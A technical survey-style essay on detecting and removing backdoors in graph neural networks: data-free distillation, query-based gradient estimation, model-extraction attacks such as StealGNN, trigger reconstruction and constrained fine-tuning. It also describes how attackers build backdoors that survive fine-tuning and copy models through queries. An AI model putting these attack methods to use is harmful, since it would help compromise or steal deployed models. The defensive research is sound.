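Here $\alpha_{ij}$ controls how likely the edge is, $G_{ij}$ is random noise, and a smaller $\lambda$ pushes $s_{ij}$ closer to 0 or 1. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in GFKD.) Because $s_{ij}$ varies smoothly with $\alpha_{ij}$, ordinary backpropagation works and needs only one pass through the teacher, compared with three for GFKD. ACGKD also progressively shrinks the graphs and shows the student the easy ones first. It took about half as long as GFKD to generate its graphs.

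On some datasets, ACGKD's student is nearly as accurate as its teacher. A GCN student reached 88.4% on MUTAG, against the teacher's 89.0%, and 77.8% on PROTEINS, against 78.0%. But part of this accuracy comes from reusing the teacher's final classification layer in the student, and without it the MUTAG figure drops to 80.0%. This is awkward for a defender because it copies part of the suspect model into its replacement. The comparison with GFKD also favours ACGKD more than it should. Jia and colleagues give GFKD 62.0% on IMDB-B, but Deng and Zhang had reported 69.2%, which is slightly above ACGKD's own 69.1%. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that ACGKD is weaker on COLLAB, the only one of the six datasets with three classes.

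### Estimating a gradient from queries

All three systems backpropagate through the teacher. Without the weights, the defender has to estimate the gradient from the teacher's outputs, which is called zeroth-order estimation.

Let $x$ be the list of $d$ numbers that describe a graph's features, and $L(x)$ the loss that the defender computes from the model's response. Choose a random direction $u$ of length 1 and a small step $\varepsilon$. For a smooth loss, a Taylor expansion gives

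$$L(x \pm \varepsilon u) = L(x) \pm \varepsilon\, u \cdot \nabla L(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, u^{\top} \nabla^2 L(x)\, u \pm O(\varepsilon^3).$$

Subtracting the two versions cancels the first and third terms, so

$$\frac{L(x + \varepsilon u) - L(x - \varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon} = u \cdot \nabla L(x) + O(\varepsilon^2).$$

This is the slope of the loss in the direction $u$, and it costs two queries. Multiplying it by $u$ turns it back into a list of $d$ numbers. If $u$ is equally likely to point anywhere, the average of $(u \cdot \nabla L)\,u$ is $\nabla L / d$, because each squared coordinate of $u$ averages $1/d$ and the cross terms cancel. The estimate from $m$ directions is therefore

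$$\hat{g} = \frac{d}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{L(x + \varepsilon u_k) - L(x - \varepsilon u_k)}{2\varepsilon}\, u_k.$$

The gradient estimate is right on average but noisy. With $m$ random directions and $d$ feature values, its expected squared error is about $(d-1)/m$ times the squared length of the true gradient. A graph of 20 nodes with 10 features each has $d = 200$, so even with 50 directions the error is about twice as long as the gradient. The search still moves in the right direction on average, but it needs many steps.

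The cost adds up quickly. With 50 directions, each step takes 100 queries. If a graph needs 200 steps, it costs 20,000 queries, and 500 graphs cost

$$2 \times 50 \times 200 \times 500 = 10{,}000{,}000.$$

This would take a little over a day at a hundred queries a second, and nearly four months at one a second. It would probably cost too much on a paid service, and most providers would notice the queries.

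The estimate doesn't work directly for edges, because a service accepts only whole edges and a tiny change in an edge's probability usually leaves the submitted graph unchanged. GFKD's two-graph estimate suits edges better, since both of its graphs contain only whole edges. A defender could use GFKD's estimate for edges and the formula above for continuous features.

Hard labels cause a similar problem, since a small change to the features rarely changes the predicted class, and the estimated slope is zero when the class stays the same. *CaBaGe* (2024), a paper on copying image classifiers, also reports that gradients estimated from differences take many queries and work less well when the service returns only hard labels.

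### How a shared generator cuts the cost

The ten million queries come from optimising every graph separately, so that nothing learned from one graph helps with the next. A generator with weights $w$ avoids this. If $x = \mathcal{G}_w(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w L = \left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial w}\right)^{\top} \nabla_x L.$$

Only $\nabla_x L$ requires queries, because the defender owns the generator and can compute the other factor exactly. If training takes 200 steps, with 10 graphs per step and 50 directions per graph, it uses $2 \times 50 \times 10 \times 200 = 200{,}000$ queries, a fiftieth of the previous total. The trained generator can then produce 500 graphs or 5,000, and labelling each takes one more query. Training may well need more than 200 steps, since the generator has to learn to make many different graphs, but the number of queries no longer grows in proportion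 to the size of the final set.

The defender can save more queries by not estimating the original model's gradient. The defender is training a student anyway and can backpropagate through that instead. Each generated graph then needs only one query to get the original model's output, or 2,000 queries in this example. The student's gradient is a poor approximation of the original model's at first, but it improves as the student comes to resemble the original.

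*Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared these options in StealGNN, the data-free copying attack mentioned earlier. The first version estimates the original model's gradient, using only two directions and a one-sided formula that needs fewer queries. The second backpropagates through a single copy of the model. The third trains two copies and rewards the generator for graphs on which they disagree, so the generator can be updated without querying the original model.

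The estimated gradient brought little benefit. The first version reached 94.0% fidelity against a GCN on Cora, and the second reached 93.7% with otherwise identical settings. Hard labels may explain this. StealGNN smooths each label, for example from (1, 0, 0) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), but the smoothed label still changes only when the hard label does. Most of the measured slope must then come from the copy's side of the loss, which the attacker can compute without any queries.

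### How good are the copies?

StealGNN's results are the best available evidence that artificial graphs can work without weights, data or soft labels. The table shows the share of test nodes on which the copy agreed with the original GCN when the generator was trained with two copies. Computers is a slightly smaller version of the Amazon product network described earlier, and OGB-Arxiv is a citation network with 169,343 nodes and 40 classes.

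| What the copy trained on | Cora | PubMed | Computers | OGB-Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real training graph | 92.8% | 97.9% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Generated nodes and edges | 93.8% | 95.1% | 83.6% | 80.8% |
| Generated nodes, no edges between them | 93.4% | 94.5% | 83.2% | 81.2% |
| Output of an untrained generator | 81.8% | 76.5% | 63.9% | 68.6% |

On the two smaller citation networks, Cora and PubMed, the copies are also about as accurate as the originals. On Computers, accuracy falls from 80.6% to 70.2%, a large loss for a defender who plans to replace the original with the copy.

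Surprisingly, copies trained on isolated nodes (third row) did almost as well as copies trained on generated networks. On these datasets, the copies seem to learn mostly from the features and can still use real edges reasonably well through message passing at test time. High fidelity is therefore weak evidence that a generator has reproduced the structure of the real graph. However, the StealGNN experiments also found that copying got much worse when a strict similarity threshold left the generated graphs with almost no edges, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

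Zhuang and colleagues set a budget of 100 queries, but in their algorithm 100 is the number of training rounds. In each round, they train the copy on five newly generated graphs, and some versions also query the original model during two generator updates. That makes 500 to 1,100 calls. Each call covers a graph of 250 nodes, so the attack collects at least 125,000 node labels, while their version of Cora has 2,485 nodes. This is far below ten million, but it wouldn't be a small budget if a service charged by the node.

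More queries don't always help. When Zhao and colleagues raised the query budget twentyfold on Computers, from the smallest to the largest of their five levels, the version with two copies improved from 73% to 82%, but the soft-label version fell from 68% to 56%, with a standard deviation of 28 points at the larger budget. The attacks in their comparison had access to real features and edges, so the results may be optimistic for a defender who has neither. On three other networks, including OGB-Arxiv, the data-free attacks typically came within five points of the strongest attacks that used real data.

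Some recent work has moved away from synthesis. The attack in *Dagger* queries the neighbourhoods of chosen real nodes, with a budget of 5% of the original training graph, and needs only hard labels. A defender without any data cannot use this method, but it supports the earlier point that a small real sample is worth looking for.

### Repairing a model with artificial graphs

These systems all use their graphs to train a copy of the model. The first idea in the survey by Yang and colleagues was to use such graphs to repair the original model. The closest tested example comes from privacy research. *GraphGuard* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that has trained a GNN on someone else's graph without permission. The cloud provider hosting the model has to make it "unlearn" that graph, but the graph's owner refuses to share the edges, which may be private transactions or expensive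 laboratory results.

The owner does supply the node features, and GraphGuard synthesises edges to go with them. It trains a generator $g$ that places nodes in an abstract space and joins any two that land close together. The training objective is

$$\min_{g} \; 1 - \mathcal{A}\big(f(g(X))\big),$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $f$ is the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ is a membership inference model, a classifier that judges from $f$'s outputs whether a graph was part of its training data. The generator is thus looking for edges that make the model respond as if it had seen the graph before. They don't have to be the real ones.

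GraphGuard does this twice, once for the graph to forget ($\tilde{G}_p$) and once for the legitimate training data ($\tilde{G}_r$), whose node features the company provides. It then fine-tunes the model's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}_r)\big) - \alpha\, L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G}_p)\big).$$

The loss $L$ compares the model's predictions with those it made before fine-tuning. The first term preserves the model's behaviour on the legitimate data, and the second changes it on the graph to forget. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

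The tests covered three citation networks and four GNN designs. For a GCN on Cora, membership inference on the unwanted nodes was right about 87% of the time before unlearning and 52% afterwards, which is close to chance. The repaired models were at most 2.3 points less accurate than models retrained without the unwanted graph. The method didn't always work. For one design on CiteSeer, another citation network, membership inference accuracy fell only from 61% to 60%.

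This is encouraging for backdoor removal because the loss has the form that the survey seems to describe, and the artificial graphs were good enough to preserve the model's accuracy. But the cloud provider had the weights and real node features for both sets of graphs, and Wu and colleagues leave synthesising the features to future work. The provider also knew which nodes the model should forget, whereas a defender against a backdoor first has to find the trigger. Finally, a model might forget the poisoned graphs it trained on but keep the rule it learned from them, and so still respond to the trigger in new graphs.

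### Missing classes and unrealistic graphs

If the artificial graphs contain no examples of a class, a student may never learn it properly, and fine-tuning may damage it unnoticed. GFKD reduces this risk by setting the target labels itself. DFAD-GNN has no term to control the labels, so its generator could concentrate on whichever classes produce the most disagreement. Zhao and colleagues found that data-free copying can match attacks with real data when the generated queries cover the classes well. They also attribute the difficulty of OGB-Arxiv more to its 40 classes than to its size. For images, *CaBaGe* addresses the problem by using several generators and explicitly balancing the classes, and a similar approach should be possible for graphs.

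A defender can at least check for missing classes by counting how many artificial graphs the original model assigns to each class. This won't reveal gaps within a class. For example, a set might contain plenty of "fake" Twitter accounts that all have the same kind of follower network.

Realism is harder to check without real graphs. A search for confident predictions can produce a molecule with impossible bonds, because the loss does not rule them out. Deng and Zhang say they aim to transfer knowledge, not to produce real graphs, and *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* describes generated queries as structurally valid but different in distribution from the private data. The experiments above show that a student can still learn a lot from such graphs, but it may match the teacher on them and do worse on real inputs. *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box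 Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* reports this kind of overfitting to generated data in copies of recommender systems.

Knowledge of the field can help rule out unrealistic graphs. For example, a chemist knows how many bonds a carbon atom forms and can reject impossible molecules before using them. With a backdoored model, there is also a risk that searching for graphs it confidently assigns to the target class will reproduce the trigger.

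### When the training data is one large graph

In node classification, the training set is often a single network, which is rarely practical to synthesise in full: one the size of Cora has about 3.7 million possible edges. But a two-layer GNN's prediction for a node depends only on what lies within two steps of it, so many small neighbourhoods can replace the large network. StealGNN generates graphs of 250 nodes, each with about 31,000 possible edges, and even graphs of 50 nodes gave satisfactory accuracy on Cora and PubMed.

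The node features can become the bottleneck instead. Each node in Cora has 1,433 features, so a 250-node graph needs about 358,000 values. A zeroth-order estimate from two directions gives almost no information about a gradient with that many components, which is another reason to backpropagate through a copy of the model.

Generators for this task also rely on an assumption about which nodes are linked. One of StealGNN's generators links nodes with similar features, as DFAD-GNN does. This suits citation networks, where papers mostly cite others on the same subject, much better than fraud networks, where fraudsters mainly deal with honest customers. The tendency of similar nodes to be linked is called homophily, and *Model Extraction Without Graphs Structure*, a study of copying GNNs without access to the real edges, identifies it as the main factor in whether the attack succeeds.

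Finally, a service that stores the graph itself may not accept artificial graphs. This is most likely with a transductive GNN, which makes predictions only for nodes that were present during training. An inductive GNN can also classify nodes in new graphs.

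## How can an unknown trigger be reconstructed?

A defender needs a trigger both to apply the survey's fine-tuning idea, which suppresses the trigger, and to test a distilled copy of the model. The attacker keeps the real trigger secret, so the defender has to search for a pattern with the same effect. The defender can recognize a planted trigger because it is one small change that sends many different inputs to the same class.

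### The search on images

Researchers first reconstructed triggers for image models. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) starts from the idea that a backdoor is a shortcut. Making a model read every traffic sign as "stop" normally takes a large change to each image. If a planted white square has the same effect, the smallest sufficient change can't be larger than the square.

They describe a candidate trigger by a mask $m$, which sets how far to overwrite each pixel (from 0, not at all, to 1, completely), and a pattern $p$, which holds the new colours. For a suspected target class $c$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the search solves

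$$\min_{m,\,p} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(c,\; f((1-m) \odot x + m \odot p)\big) + \lambda \,\|m\|_1.$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model $f$ gives class $c$ a high probability, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The last term adds up the mask's entries, so it roughly counts the overwritten pixels. The search adjusts the weight $\lambda$ so that the model assigns more than 99% of the images to class $c$.

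Since the target class is unknown, the defender repeats the search for every class and looks for a pattern that is much smaller than the rest. If $s_c$ is the size of the pattern for class $c$, its anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_c - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their own median. A small pattern with an index above 2 counts as a trigger. This test flagged all six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tried, and none of the clean versions.

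Only some of the reconstructed patterns looked like the planted triggers. In a model that reads handwritten digits, the reconstruction of a 4×4 white square was in the right place but missing a few pixels. In a face-recognition model whose attacker had designed the trigger to activate particular neurons, the pattern appeared in a different part of the image, with a mask about a tenth as large. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for such differences: a model may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, and the size penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

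### Searching with queries alone

Neural Cleanse needs gradients, and therefore the weights. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, replaced the gradients with queries that return class probabilities. Their system, B3D, gives each pixel $i$ a probability $q_i = \frac{1}{2}(\tanh\theta_i + 1)$ of belonging to the mask. It draws $k$ random masks, measures the loss $F$ of each, and estimates the gradient as

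$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} F\big(m^{(j)}\big) \cdot 2\big(m_i^{(j)} - q_i\big).$$

B3D makes a pixel more likely to be included in the mask if the masks that include it have lower losses, as GFKD does with edges. It uses a zeroth-order estimate like the one described earlier for the colours. The mask and the colours each take 50 samples, so one step needs 100 evaluations of the loss, and each evaluation queries the model on every image in the current batch.

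On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, B3D correctly classified 97.5% of models as backdoored or clean, compared with 95% for Neural Cleanse. The two methods tied on two other datasets.

B3D also works without real images, which matters more here. Dong and colleagues started each image as random noise and used queries to adjust it until the model assigned it to a chosen class. Accuracy stayed the same on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs. Noise didn't work for larger photographs, so they used images from a pretrained generator instead. They warn that the artificial images must cover the classes evenly. If most of them already belong to class $c$, a tiny pattern is enough to move the rest there, and the search produces a false trigger. An unbalanced set of artificial graphs would presumably cause the same problem.

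Reconstruction is much harder when the model returns only hard labels. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) explains that estimating the gradient from labels requires every triggered image to lie close to the boundary of the target class, which is difficult to arrange when the trigger is unknown. AEVA therefore only tries to detect the backdoor. It blends each image with a real image of class $c$ until the result lies near the boundary, then searches for a small change that moves the blended image across. In a backdoored model, these changes tend to concentrate on the trigger's pixels and form a sharp peak. A single image is unreliable, because 47% of the peaks for backdoored classes fell within the normal range. With six images, the chance that all of them miss the backdoor is $0.47^6$, or about 1%.

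AEVA needs 40 clean images per class. It identified 92% to 97% of backdoored models along with their target class, but did worse with large triggers or several target classes. It also doesn't produce a trigger that a defender could use for fine-tuning. Blending has no obvious counterpart for graphs, because they can differ in their number of nodes and an edge is either present or absent.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system that also uses only the model's ordinary predictions and achieved almost perfect results in tests. It starts from broad templates of known attacks and optimises a smoothed version of the attack success rate. A template for graphs would be easy to write, for example "a dense random subgraph of about ten nodes".

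### What changes on graphs

A graph has no corners and no fixed order of nodes. The defender doesn't know how many nodes the trigger has, which edges join them, what features they carry, or which nodes of the input they replace. Even for a four-node trigger in a 20-node graph, there are 4,845 choices of nodes and 64 ways to wire them, or about 310,000 candidates, not counting features. The 13-node trigger from the Twitter experiment has 78 possible edges, so it can be wired in about $3 \times 10^{23}$ ways.

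The search is easier than these numbers suggest, because many candidates may work. The fixed-subgraph attack by Zhang and colleagues places the trigger on different random nodes in every poisoned graph, so the model probably learns to respond to it almost anywhere. The Twitter experiment showed that the exact edges also hardly matter if the density is similar. But *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) points out that a trigger may be sparse or dense, so a defender can't simply look for dense subgraphs.

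Comparing sizes across classes is also difficult when there are only two classes, such as "fake" and "genuine", as in many graph tasks. The median is then halfway between the two sizes, so the anomaly index is $1/1.4826$, or about 0.67, for both classes and can never reach 2, however small one of the patterns is. Dong and colleagues add a rule that flags any pattern smaller than a quarter of the median. With two classes, this requires one pattern to be less than a seventh the size of the other, and a dense 13-node subgraph may well be too large to qualify.

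Reconstructing the trigger is much easier once an attacker has sent a triggered graph. The 2022 explainability paper uses the fact that deleting the trigger from such a graph changes the predicted probabilities considerably, while deleting a harmless subgraph does not.

### How GCleaner reconstructs a trigger

GCleaner, from Zhang and colleagues' *No Matter What You Do*, reconstructs triggers from a backdoored GNN, but they tested it only on graph classification. It uses the model's weights and a small set of clean graphs, by default 3% of the data.

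The search relies on a regularity in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which it represents whole graphs before classifying them. Zhang and colleagues measured how alike these are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. In a clean model, inserting a trigger into the graphs raised the similarity only from 0.37 to 0.42. In models backdoored by four different attacks, it rose from between 0.42 and 0.50 to between 0.79 and 0.91. GCleaner therefore looks for a pattern that gives different graphs similar embeddings:

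1. GNNExplainer, a tool for explaining a GNN's predictions, estimates how much each node of a clean graph contributes to the result.
2. GCleaner selects the $n$ nodes that contribute least.
3. A small network, the generator, takes the features of these nodes and outputs new features and new edges. It rounds each edge to 0 or 1 to build the graph, but computes gradients from the unrounded values.
4. The new subgraph replaces the selected nodes, and the model computes the embedding of the altered graph.
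5. The loss compares the altered graphs in pairs and falls as their similarity rises, up to a threshold. If the threshold were 0.9, a pair with a similarity of 0.6 would add 0.3 to the loss, and a pair at 0.95 would add nothing.

Replacing unimportant nodes with the pattern makes the search stricter, because the pattern then has to override the evidence for the original class, as a planted trigger usually does. If the pattern replaced important nodes, the prediction might change simply because that evidence was gone.

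The loss doesn't refer to a target class, so one search is enough, and having only two classes isn't a problem. GCleaner also has no size penalty, because the defender fixes $n$ in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue that the exact value of $n$ is unimportant, since message passing tends to gather the trigger's effect in one critical node. Their test only partly supports this. With $n = 1$, the fixed-subgraph attack still succeeded 23% of the time after GCleaner repaired the model, while the largest value they tried reduced clean accuracy to 81%.

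### A pattern that fools the model may not be the trigger

To test whether placement matters, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with patterns on randomly chosen nodes. They then trained the model to ignore each reconstructed pattern (unlearning) and attacked it with the real trigger. The table shows how often the reconstructed pattern made the original model misclassify graphs, and how often the real trigger still worked after unlearning. The paper doesn't name the dataset for this test, but the figures match its results for AIDS, a dataset of molecules. Exp-BA is an attack that puts its trigger on the most important nodes, and Motif-BA builds its trigger from small patterns that recur in the data.

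| Attack | Random placement: pattern fools model | Random placement: real trigger after unlearning | GNNExplainer placement: pattern fools model | GNNExplainer placement: real trigger after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed subgraph | 95.8% | 15.3% | 98.4% | 6.6% |
| GTA | 100% | 17.5% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Exp-BA | 88.6% | 19.1% | 97.7% | 6.8% |
| Motif-BA | 82.2% | 30.8% | 79.7% | 4.1% |

The randomly placed patterns worked as triggers 82% to 100% of the time, so a defender would have had little reason to doubt them. But after unlearning them, the model still responded to the real trigger 15% to 31% of the time, compared with 2% to 7% when the patterns were placed using GNNExplainer. Against Motif-BA, the random patterns worked slightly more often than those placed with GNNExplainer, but unlearning them left the real trigger with over seven times the success rate. Two other explainers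 did about as well as GNNExplainer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that randomly placed patterns tend to exploit a naturally occurring weakness in the model, so they can change the prediction without representing the backdoor. Clean models have such weaknesses too, which is why GTA's triggers partly work on them. This explanation is plausible, but another of their measurements doesn't fit it well. They compared the model's features for graphs containing the reconstructed pattern and graphs containing the real trigger. In three of the four attacks, the randomly placed patterns matched the real trigger more closely (0.81 against 0.62 for GTA). It is therefore unclear why placing patterns on unimportant nodes helps so much.

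Wang and colleagues had met a similar problem in the face-recognition model described above. When they switched off the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most to the reconstructed pattern, the pattern's success rate fell to 10%, but the real trigger still worked 87% of the time. A defender who tested only the reconstructed pattern would have thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

An imperfect reconstruction can still help remove a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned this model on images that carried the reconstructed pattern but kept their correct labels, the real trigger's success rate fell to 3.7%. Fine-tuning on clean images alone reduced it to 11%, so the pattern accounts for only part of the drop. The evidence is stronger in their four models with ordinary poisoned training data, where the real trigger still worked at least 93% of the time after fine-tuning on clean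 images alone, but less than 7% of the time when the reconstructed pattern was added.

A defender without the real trigger should probably reconstruct several patterns from different starting points, use some for fine-tuning, and keep the others for testing. Testing on these patterns is weaker than testing on the real trigger, since they might all differ from it in the same way.

### What a black-box version would need

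Someone who has downloaded a model can run GCleaner's search almost as it stands and needs only a substitute for the clean graphs. A defender limited to queries has to replace nearly everything:

| Ingredient | GCleaner's source | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Clean graphs | A small sample of real data | Public or artificial graphs |
| Node importance | GNNExplainer, which uses gradients | Delete each node in turn and query the change in class probabilities |
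| Updates to the generator | Backpropagation through the model | Estimates from random edges and small feature changes |
| Measure of success | Similarity of embeddings | Probability of a chosen class, with a size penalty |

The clean graphs look easiest to replace. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the AIDS models using graphs from NCI1 (also molecules) or COLLAB (collaboration networks). The real triggers then succeeded 9% to 13% of the time, and clean accuracy was 88% to 93%, compared with about 95% with real AIDS graphs. If collaboration networks can stand in for molecules, the graphs don't have to be realistic, so artificial ones may also work. The defender should leave out artificial graphs that the model already assigns to the suspected target class, because the trigger can't move them into that class and they may already contain something like it.

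Estimating node importance from soft labels takes few queries. A graph of 20 nodes takes 21, one for the original graph and one for each node deletion.

Training the generator takes far more queries. B3D's estimate suits edges well because its mask entries, like edges, are either present or absent. But with 100 evaluations per step, 20 graphs per batch and 200 steps, the search would take 400,000 queries for each class. Backpropagating through a copy of the model, the shortcut from the previous section, is risky here because a copy trained on graphs without the trigger may not contain the backdoor. Its gradients would then lead to the copy's own weaknesses instead. The defender would at least have to check every candidate trigger on the original model.

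The embeddings are the hardest to replace. Class probabilities are a poor substitute, especially with two classes, because any pattern that moves all the graphs firmly into one class makes their probabilities nearly identical. The defender would have to go back to Neural Cleanse's loss and search each class separately. Placing the patterns on unimportant nodes needs only queries, so it might preserve some of GCleaner's advantage, but no published experiment seems to have combined it with that loss.

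When a model returns only hard labels, the defender cannot see a candidate trigger's progress on any single graph, but can still measure the share of graphs the trigger sends to the target class. A rise from 5 graphs in 100 to 6 is a usable signal.

### Triggers that the search may miss

Feature-only attacks such as SPEAR insert no subgraph, so a defender can keep the edges fixed and search for a mask and new feature values, much as in reconstructing an image trigger. GCleaner's generator can also produce features, but all four attacks in its main tests insert subgraphs. Restricting the search to realistic features would be a mistake, because some triggers have features that differ markedly from those of clean data, as Sui and colleagues note.

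Other triggers are not fixed patterns. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, observe that existing image methods fail to detect triggers such as a change in the style of the whole picture. The closest counterpart in a graph would be a change in a global property, and Yang and colleagues list global properties among the possible triggers. A search for a small subgraph would probably miss such a trigger.

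GTA makes a different trigger for each graph, so searching for a single shared pattern works poorly against it. GCleaner works better because its generator takes each graph's node features as input and can vary the pattern to suit them. In the table above, GCleaner suppressed GTA more than any other attack. However, *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) describes GTA as training the model to give triggered graphs embeddings similar to those of normal graphs in the target class. A pattern that only imitates the target class would then also make the embeddings similar, and GCleaner could not use its loss to tell that pattern from the trigger.

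A model may also contain several triggers. Wang and colleagues planted nine in a traffic-sign model, all targeting the same class, and each run of Neural Cleanse found only one. After three rounds of searching and repairing the model, each trigger worked less than 5% of the time. Dong and colleagues' method, B3D, similarly reconstructed only one of two triggers. A black-box defender can't repair the original model between rounds, but could penalise candidates that resemble triggers already found, or repair a copy of the model and search the copy again.

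If the triggers have different target classes, searching class by class can still find them, but the size comparison stops working once small patterns are common. In the traffic-sign model, this happened when more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor. A trigger may also work only on inputs from one class. The defender then has to search every pair of original and target classes, so ten classes require 90 searches instead of 10.

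Finally, an attacker who knows about GCleaner can train the model to give triggered graphs dissimilar embeddings. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on the AIDS dataset, the attacker could not keep both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy. But the trigger search then found only an ordinary weakness in the model, and unlearning it did not fully remove the backdoor. An attacker who needs only an occasional success might accept a lower success rate in exchange for a backdoor that is harder to remove.

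## Can fine-tuning under a constrained loss erase the trigger?

The simplest repair, which doesn't require the trigger, is to continue training the backdoored model on clean graphs with correct labels, in the hope of erasing the hidden rule. On graphs, this usually weakens the backdoor without removing it.

*Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, the paper that introduced GraphNAD, tested this on PROTEINS after a GTA attack. Before repair, the models on average assigned 94% of triggered graphs to the target class and had a clean accuracy of 74%. The table shows the attack success rate after repair with different amounts of clean data. In the distillation rows, the backdoored model is the student and a fine-tuned copy of it is the teacher. A GAT is a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

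| Model and repair | 5% clean data | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, fine-tuning | 84% | 80% | 72% | 63% |
| GCN, distillation | 72% | 70% | 48% | 59% |
| GAT, fine-tuning | 86% | 63% | 58% | 39% |
| GAT, distillation | 79% | 52% | 32% | 23% |
| GIN, fine-tuning | 42% | 36% | 27% | 23% |
| GIN, distillation | 41% | 31% | 23% | 21% |

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning needs 20% clean data to bring attack success below 25%, and distillation needs 15%. The table supports this only for GIN. A GCN fine-tuned on 20% of the data, or about 220 graphs, still assigned 63% of triggered graphs to the target class. The distilled GCN did worse with 20% of the data than with 15%, so differences of ten points may be noise.

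The GIN results are hard to interpret. With 5% clean data, the fine-tuned GIN's accuracy was only 60%, which is what a model would score on PROTEINS by always choosing the larger class. Part of the drop in attack success may be general damage to the model. With 20% clean data, accuracy was back up to 70%, and the attack success rate of 23% may be close to full removal, because clean models of three other designs in Yang and colleagues' GraphProt experiments assigned 17% to 21% of GTA-triggered PROTEINS graphs to the target class.

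### Why clean graphs leave the trigger in place

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the loss depends on it. A backdoored model already classifies most clean graphs well, so its loss on them is low and the gradients are small. In *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022) measured the gradients of a backdoored traffic-sign classifier. For 90% of the clean images, the L1 norm of the full gradient was 0.001 or less.

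The weights that carry the backdoor may get no gradient. Suppose a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, and only the trigger makes its input positive. The neuron outputs zero on every clean graph, and a small change to its weights doesn't change that output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, however long the defender trains.

Attackers can design triggers to survive fine-tuning. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, studied GNNs pretrained on many kinds of graph and released for others to adapt. When they fine-tuned a pretrained GCN for a new task, most of its weights barely changed, so they looked for triggers that work through those stable weights. While training the trigger generator, they add random noise to the weights that fine-tuning is likely to change, so that the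 triggers it learns to produce don't depend on them.

*Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar result for models that generate graphs. Extra training on clean graphs, however long, left the attack success rate close to its original level.

Removing part of the network before fine-tuning helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues tested this method, called fine-pruning, on GCNs with six datasets. Against GTA, it reduced the attack success rate from 74–100% to 15–36%, but also lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 15 points. It did worse against the fixed-subgraph attack, which still succeeded 31% to 54% of the time.

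### Writing the constraint down

A defender who has a reconstructed trigger $\hat\Delta$ can put it into clean graphs and train the model to ignore it. Wang and colleagues' image experiments, described earlier, showed how much more effective this can be than fine-tuning on clean inputs alone. However, the model may also forget something useful.

One natural version of the survey's "constrained loss" is

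$$\min_\theta \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_G\big\|f_\theta(G \oplus \hat\Delta) - f_\theta(G)\big\|^2}_{S(\theta)} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_G\big\|f_\theta(G) - f_0(G)\big\|^2}_{C(\theta)} \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f_\theta$ and $f_0$ give the raw class scores of the model under repair and the original model, and the averages run over ordinary graphs $G$. $S$ measures how much the trigger changes the scores. $C$ measures how far the model's behaviour on ordinary graphs has moved from the original's, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest value of $C$ the defender will accept.

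Gradient descent does not handle a hard limit directly, so in practice the defender adds the constraint to the loss as a penalty:

$$L(\theta) = S(\theta) + \mu\, C(\theta).$$

A larger $\mu$ corresponds to a smaller $\varepsilon$.

A toy model illustrates the effect of $\mu$. It scores Twitter accounts and labels an account "genuine" when the score is above 1. A single weight $b$ sets how much a densely connected group of followers adds to the score, and poisoning has raised it to 1. One genuine account, with a fairly dense group of followers, scores $0.9 + 0.5b$. A fake account scores 0.2 without the trigger and $0.2 + 1.5b$ with it.

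The trigger's effect on the fake account is $1.5b$, so $S = 2.25b^2$. The genuine account's score changes by $0.5(b-1)$ during the repair, so $C = 0.25(b-1)^2$. The fake account's score without its trigger does not depend on $b$. Setting the derivative of $L$ to zero gives $b = \mu/(9+\mu)$.

| $\mu$ | $b$ after repair | Genuine account | Fake account with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1 | 1.4, "genuine" | 1.7, "genuine" |
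| 1 | 0.1 | 0.95, "fake" | 0.35, "fake" |
| 6 | 0.4 | 1.1, "genuine" | 0.8, "fake" |
| 36 | 0.8 | 1.3, "genuine" | 1.4, "genuine" |

With $\mu = 1$, the constraint is too weak, so the repair disables the trigger but makes the model misclassify the genuine account. With $\mu = 36$, the constraint is too strong and the backdoor still works. Any value between about 2.3 and 10 lets the model classify both accounts correctly.

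A suitable $\mu$ exists only because the trigger and the genuine account depend on $b$ to different degrees. If the genuine account had 0.7 points of other evidence instead of 0.9, it would need $b$ above 0.6, while disabling the trigger needs $b$ below 0.53, so no $\mu$ would work. If genuine accounts never had dense groups of followers, the repair could set $b$ to zero without harm. A real model has many weights and can often separate the two better than this example does, but the same conflict arises whenever the trigger resembles something that matters in ordinary graphs.

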